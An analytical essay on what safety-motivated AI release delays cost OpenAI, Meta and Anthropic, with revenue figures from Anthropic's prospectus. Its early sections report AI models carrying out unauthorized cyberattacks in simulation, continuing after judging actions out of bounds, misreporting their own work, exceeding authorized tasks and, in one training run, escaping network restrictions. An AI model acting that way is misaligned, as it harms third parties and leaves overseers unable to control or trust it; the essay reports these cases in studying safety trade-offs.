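In August 2026, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached "Critical", the highest level of cyber risk in its safety framework. Reuters reported that the company had paused internal Astra work that didn't meet stricter controls. OpenAI also paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, according to its *Path to Astra*. It launched Astra in early September. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and only a small group of testers has access to the full capabilities.

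By then OpenAI had confirmed the Critical rating. With the right tools, the model could find new security flaws and work out how to exploit them without human help, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

The restrictions made the product safer without making the underlying model any more careful. The UK's AI Security Institute tested Astra before its release, with OpenAI's standard safeguards switched off. In a simulation, Astra completed an unauthorized attack on a software supply chain in 29.2 per cent of runs, as Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reported. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, did so in 6.3 per cent of runs, and GPT-5.5 never did in a smaller set of tests. Astra sometimes carried on after reasoning that an action was out of bounds. The institute noted that Astra may have behaved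 differently if it realized it was in a simulation.

OpenAI hasn't said how much it lost because of the restrictions. They make the public version less useful to security professionals, and two weeks is more than a quarter of a typical lead. But selling a restricted version brings in revenue that a full delay would not, which probably makes this kind of caution much easier for a company to accept.

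OpenAI planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in late September. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in some tests the model didn't accurately disclose what it had done, and that it tended to go beyond its authorized tasks without checking back. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, and calls the decision a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds.

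The model was better in that it was less likely to give up when a task became difficult. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between this persistence and staying within limits. A developer that measured only task completion might have seen an improvement and released the model.

Shelving the model protected customers from a worse product but hasn't yet led to a better one. OpenAI hasn't published the cost, which is probably smaller than readers would guess from the word "cancelled". *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) points out that OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more GPT-6 models, Sol and Luna, the week before. OpenAI therefore lost the extra revenue from an upgrade but kept the revenue from the products already on sale. Anthropic had nothing on sale in 2022, so its delay cost it all the revenue it might have had.

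OpenAI's pause in training could be more expensive. On 20 September, an agent in training (not GPT-6.1 Astra) got around its network restrictions and contacted a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. It then paused further training of its most powerful models, along with evaluations and any use involving tools. When training stops, so does most of the improvement that makes waiting worthwhile. In the earlier example with costly development, a 24-week delay cost about 25 times as much if the product didn't improve in the meantime.

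Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in September 2026 that his company had delayed Muse by several months to work on safety and security. Infobae's *Zuckerberg cree que cada empresa tiene "la responsabilidad para avanzar al ritmo* (2026) describes Muse as Meta's personal AI agent. Zuckerberg gave no original launch date, no test results and no estimate of the cost, so the claim that the delay made Muse safer rests on his word.

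Meta may also have had less to lose by waiting than a company at the front. Muse Spark, which it released in April 2026, scored about as well in Epoch AI's data as the best model of December 2025.

Zuckerberg also argued more broadly that users will reject agents that don't do what they ask, so he expects developers that neglect alignment (making a system act as people intend) to fall behind, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). He also expects companies to be careful because harm would have serious legal and financial consequences. GPT-6.1 Astra illustrates the first half of his argument, since an agent that misreports its own work is both a bad product and a dangerous one. But that half doesn't cover an agent that does exactly what its user asks and harms somebody else, so for those cases he has to rely on liability.

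### A promise to pause, with conditions

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that sets out its safety commitments. Semafor reported that the company dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over competitors. The change limits when Anthropic will accept a delay in future. It didn't delay any product, so it didn't make any product better or safer by itself.

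On Epoch AI's scores, Anthropic has rarely had a lead of any size. In June 2026 its best released model, Claude Fable 5, was 0.3 points behind OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro. An unreleased model could have been further ahead, but on public evidence the condition for pausing would seldom hold. Anthropic would also be least willing to pause in a close race, when it would have the most to lose by pausing and haste is most likely to damage quality.

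A reasonable argument for the change is that if a careful company stops and its rivals don't, customers will use the rivals' products. But the change makes it harder for Anthropic to secure the follower's role by committing to wait.

Amodei has since called for developers to slow down together. Anthropic filed a prospectus in October 2026 to sell shares to the public, and Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in his commentary on it, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, that the company will not slow down alone. It will admit outside evaluators on its own, but it wants other measures to apply to the whole industry. In his reading, Anthropic also claims it will lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to improve AI. In the same prospectus, Anthropic warns that using AI in its own research could make capabilities advance faster than its safety work, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the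 test*.

### Anthropic's growth from a later start

Anthropic began selling Claude less than four months after ChatGPT appeared, but for two years its revenue was a small fraction of OpenAI's. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* gives Anthropic's revenue from the prospectus. Sherwood News reported OpenAI's revenue for 2024 and 2025, and The Business Times and Axios reported it for 2026.

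| Period | Anthropic, revenue earned | OpenAI, annualized revenue (unaudited) |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million | – |
| 2024 | $386 million | $6 billion |
| 2025 | $4.59 billion | over $20 billion |
| 2026 | $16.29 billion in the first half | over $40 billion in August, about $70 billion in September |

The two columns measure different things. Annualized revenue is usually the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve, so for a growing company it is well above its actual revenue for the year. The September figure for OpenAI comes from unnamed sources. Annual accounts in an American prospectus have to be audited, but half-year accounts usually aren't, so Anthropic's 2026 figure is probably unaudited.

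*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) puts Anthropic's annualized revenue at more than $65 billion in August. Anthropic left that figure blank in its prospectus, according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing*. If the estimates are roughly right, Anthropic's revenue rose from a small fraction of OpenAI's in 2024 to about the same level by the summer of 2026. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter, though he expects it to pick up again.

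This is strong evidence that the first few months didn't close the market to later entrants, but much weaker evidence that waiting helped. Anthropic's 2022 delay in releasing Claude ended in March 2023, and most of the growth came from products it released two or three years later. If it had launched Claude first, it might have grown just as fast from a larger base.

Anthropic gave up little direct revenue by waiting in 2022, because there was hardly a market yet. Its revenue for all of 2023 was less than half a day's revenue in the first half of 2026. Its larger losses may have been in fame, users and early investment, which don't appear in its accounts.

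The models are also about lifetime profits, and Anthropic has only just started to make a profit. Its operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 was its first in the six quarters shown in the prospectus. Its operating losses from the start of 2023 to the middle of 2026 still add up to about $12.3 billion. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026. That figure is a poor guide to the business because about $72.4 billion of it is an accounting charge caused by the company's rising valuation.

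A long delay would be far more expensive for Anthropic now than in 2022, when it was a 50-person startup. It has signed contracts for computing power worth roughly $637 billion by Kahawatungu's count and about $800 billion by Mowshowitz's, and it has to keep selling to pay for them. It had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, so a shortage of cash does not seem to be what would stop it from waiting.

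### Why customers chose Claude

Cloutier and colleagues attribute Anthropic's growth to coding and to agentic tasks, in which a model takes several steps on its own. Customers also use Claude for research and analysis, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. The number of customers that had spent at least $100,000 in the previous twelve months rose from about 950 in September 2025 to 11,900 a year later.

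Existing customers account for much of the growth. Anthropic reports net revenue retention of about 900 per cent, meaning that customers from a year earlier now spend about nine times as much in total. Unhappy customers would be unlikely to increase their spending that much, but the figure doesn't show whether customers stayed because Claude was better or because switching would be a nuisance. The average also depends on a few big buyers, since the five largest customers bring in about a quarter of revenue.

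General capability alone doesn't explain these choices. Anthropic's revenue more than doubled between the first and second quarters of 2026, when OpenAI's models led Epoch AI's index. Customers may have wanted the best coding model rather than the best overall, or they may have paid for several. Both companies grew enormously, even though the gaps at the top were so small that the standard economic model of quality competition would predict a price war and very low revenue for both. This suggests that buyers see differences that the index doesn't measure, or that demand grew faster than the companies could supply it.

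Safety could be one of those differences, but these figures don't isolate it. A good test would compare products of similar capability and price after one of them had a serious failure. The summer of 2026 nearly provided that test, but both companies' systems hacked outsiders, so neither company was an obvious alternative for customers who wanted to punish an unsafe developer. OpenAI's reported revenue rose steeply between August and September despite the news about its agents, but it also launched GPT-6 Astra in those weeks, and a better product could have hidden a loss of trust.

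Safety and capability also overlap in the product itself. A company that uses an agent on its code needs the agent to stay within its task and report honestly what it did. Anthropic's safety work may well have helped make Claude good at this, in which case customers paid for the result without caring why the work was done. But the revenue figures don't show that customers pay for safety that protects third parties rather than themselves.

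Cheaper rivals may provide a better test. Cloutier and colleagues think open models such as GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can now do many of the coding and agentic tasks behind Anthropic's growth. If customers keep paying more for Claude when a downloadable model does the same work, the companies that sell Claude will have a chance to find out what those customers are paying extra for.
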